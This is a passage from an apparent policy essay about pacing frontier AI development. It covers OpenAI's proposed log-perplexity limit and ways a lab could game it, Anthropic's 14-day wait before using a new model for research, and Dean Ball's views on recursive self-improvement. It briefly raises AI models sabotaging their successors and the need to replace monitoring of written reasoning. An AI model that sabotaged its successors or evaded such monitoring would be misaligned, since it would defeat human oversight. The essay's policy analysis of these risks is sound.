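A lower number means better predictions. At 0.7, a model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The measure reflects gains from better methods as well as from more chips, so a lab can't avoid the limit just by training more efficiently.

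In a proposal quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity is between about 0.68 and 0.70. He wants labs to agree not to pass a certain level until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He published OpenAI's results to start this process, although they would help competitors see where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

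The results also show that there may be little time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since been falling by 0.156 a year. A lab would take 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but less than seven weeks at the new one.

Comparing labs by their models' loss is difficult. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If a lab divided the same text into twice as many tokens without predicting it better overall, its log-perplexity would halve. Labs could avoid this problem by measuring the loss per byte of text, but they would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

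The measure also misses everything that happens after pretraining. In Anthropic's response to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. If those scores are on Epoch AI's index, the difference corresponds to roughly a 30-fold increase in training compute. A lab under a loss limit would have a strong incentive to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or to develop better training methods while it waited.

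A lab could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a loss limit would be better than nothing and could be one part of a stronger system.

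### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Amodei's November essay makes a simpler proposal, that labs wait before using a new model for research. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

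The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticized Amodei's September proposal, comparing it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres per hour to 50, when the only safe thing to do is stop. In December, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85. He supposes for the sake of argument that AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

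The delay to research would be shorter still, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model during the wait. If a new model makes research 10% faster, waiting 14 days to use it sets research back by little more than a day. If it doubles the pace, the setback is a week. Under the same assumptions, even six waits of 90 days would set research back by at most about nine months, less than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Investors don't seem to have expected the limits to hurt Anthropic either, since its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

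A two-week wait could still be a useful safety check because it gives evaluators time to look for signs of sabotage before a new model can influence its successor. Embedded evaluators could check the lab's access logs for violations of the wait. But the benefit depends on whether evaluators can find a problem in that time and whether Anthropic would extend the wait if they did.

### What Ball has said since February

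Ball has become more open to a slowdown but has not called for one. In the June interview he leaned towards expecting continuous progress rather than a sudden leap, but thought labs should "measure twice and cut once". He also cited the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's view that labs should have serious plans but avoid rigid commitments while so much is uncertain. That fits Part II, where he wanted labs to keep their promises but did not want officials to write those promises.

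He was much more worried about the government having too much control. He criticised a voluntary federal programme for testing models before release because intelligence agencies largely run it and its details will be classified. The public might never hear about the models or the standards they had to meet. An enforced pause would probably give officials more of the power he distrusts, which may be why the no-action letter appealed to him. The letter would let labs coordinate without putting the government in charge of their research.

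By October he was speaking as an OpenAI executive. In a lecture at Harvard, he argued against the "silent consensus" that machines will take over. He said people who hold this view overestimate how quickly AI will displace people, since unemployment is lower than they would have predicted from what AI can now do. The Harvard Crimson also reports that he expected AI cyberattacks to get worse and much of frontier AI governance to be "built in a state of crisis".

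That expectation is in tension with his case for delaying standards. Ball wanted to wait until officials understood the technology better, but they would have little time to learn in a crisis. If he is right about how rules will come about, drafting some beforehand would be safer, as Fist and Khan suggest. He could reply that verification would solve this problem, since bodies already working inside the labs would have the knowledge officials needed in an emergency.

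In November, Ball returned to recursive self-improvement in a post about what to call it and how to approach it. Mowshowitz discussed the post in *Quickly, There's No Time*, under the heading "Dean Ball Skies Down the Slope". Elsewhere in the article, he accepts that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun "in earnest", with people increasingly out of the loop and each advance speeding up the next. He also argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence can't arrive in 2027, or if it would fail should superintelligence take longer.

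The definition of recursive self-improvement now matters in practice. A law against it in Ball's broad sense would ban ordinary work at every lab. Amodei's proposed speed limit therefore applies to "full" recursive self-improvement, a term legislators would have to define.

Since February, leaders at the labs have gone from setting dates for automated research to asking for limits on it, and outside evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic. The White House Accord commits six companies to hiring auditors. But American law still doesn't limit how fast a lab may automate its research, and the labs can change their voluntary limits at any time. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run could end as early as January.
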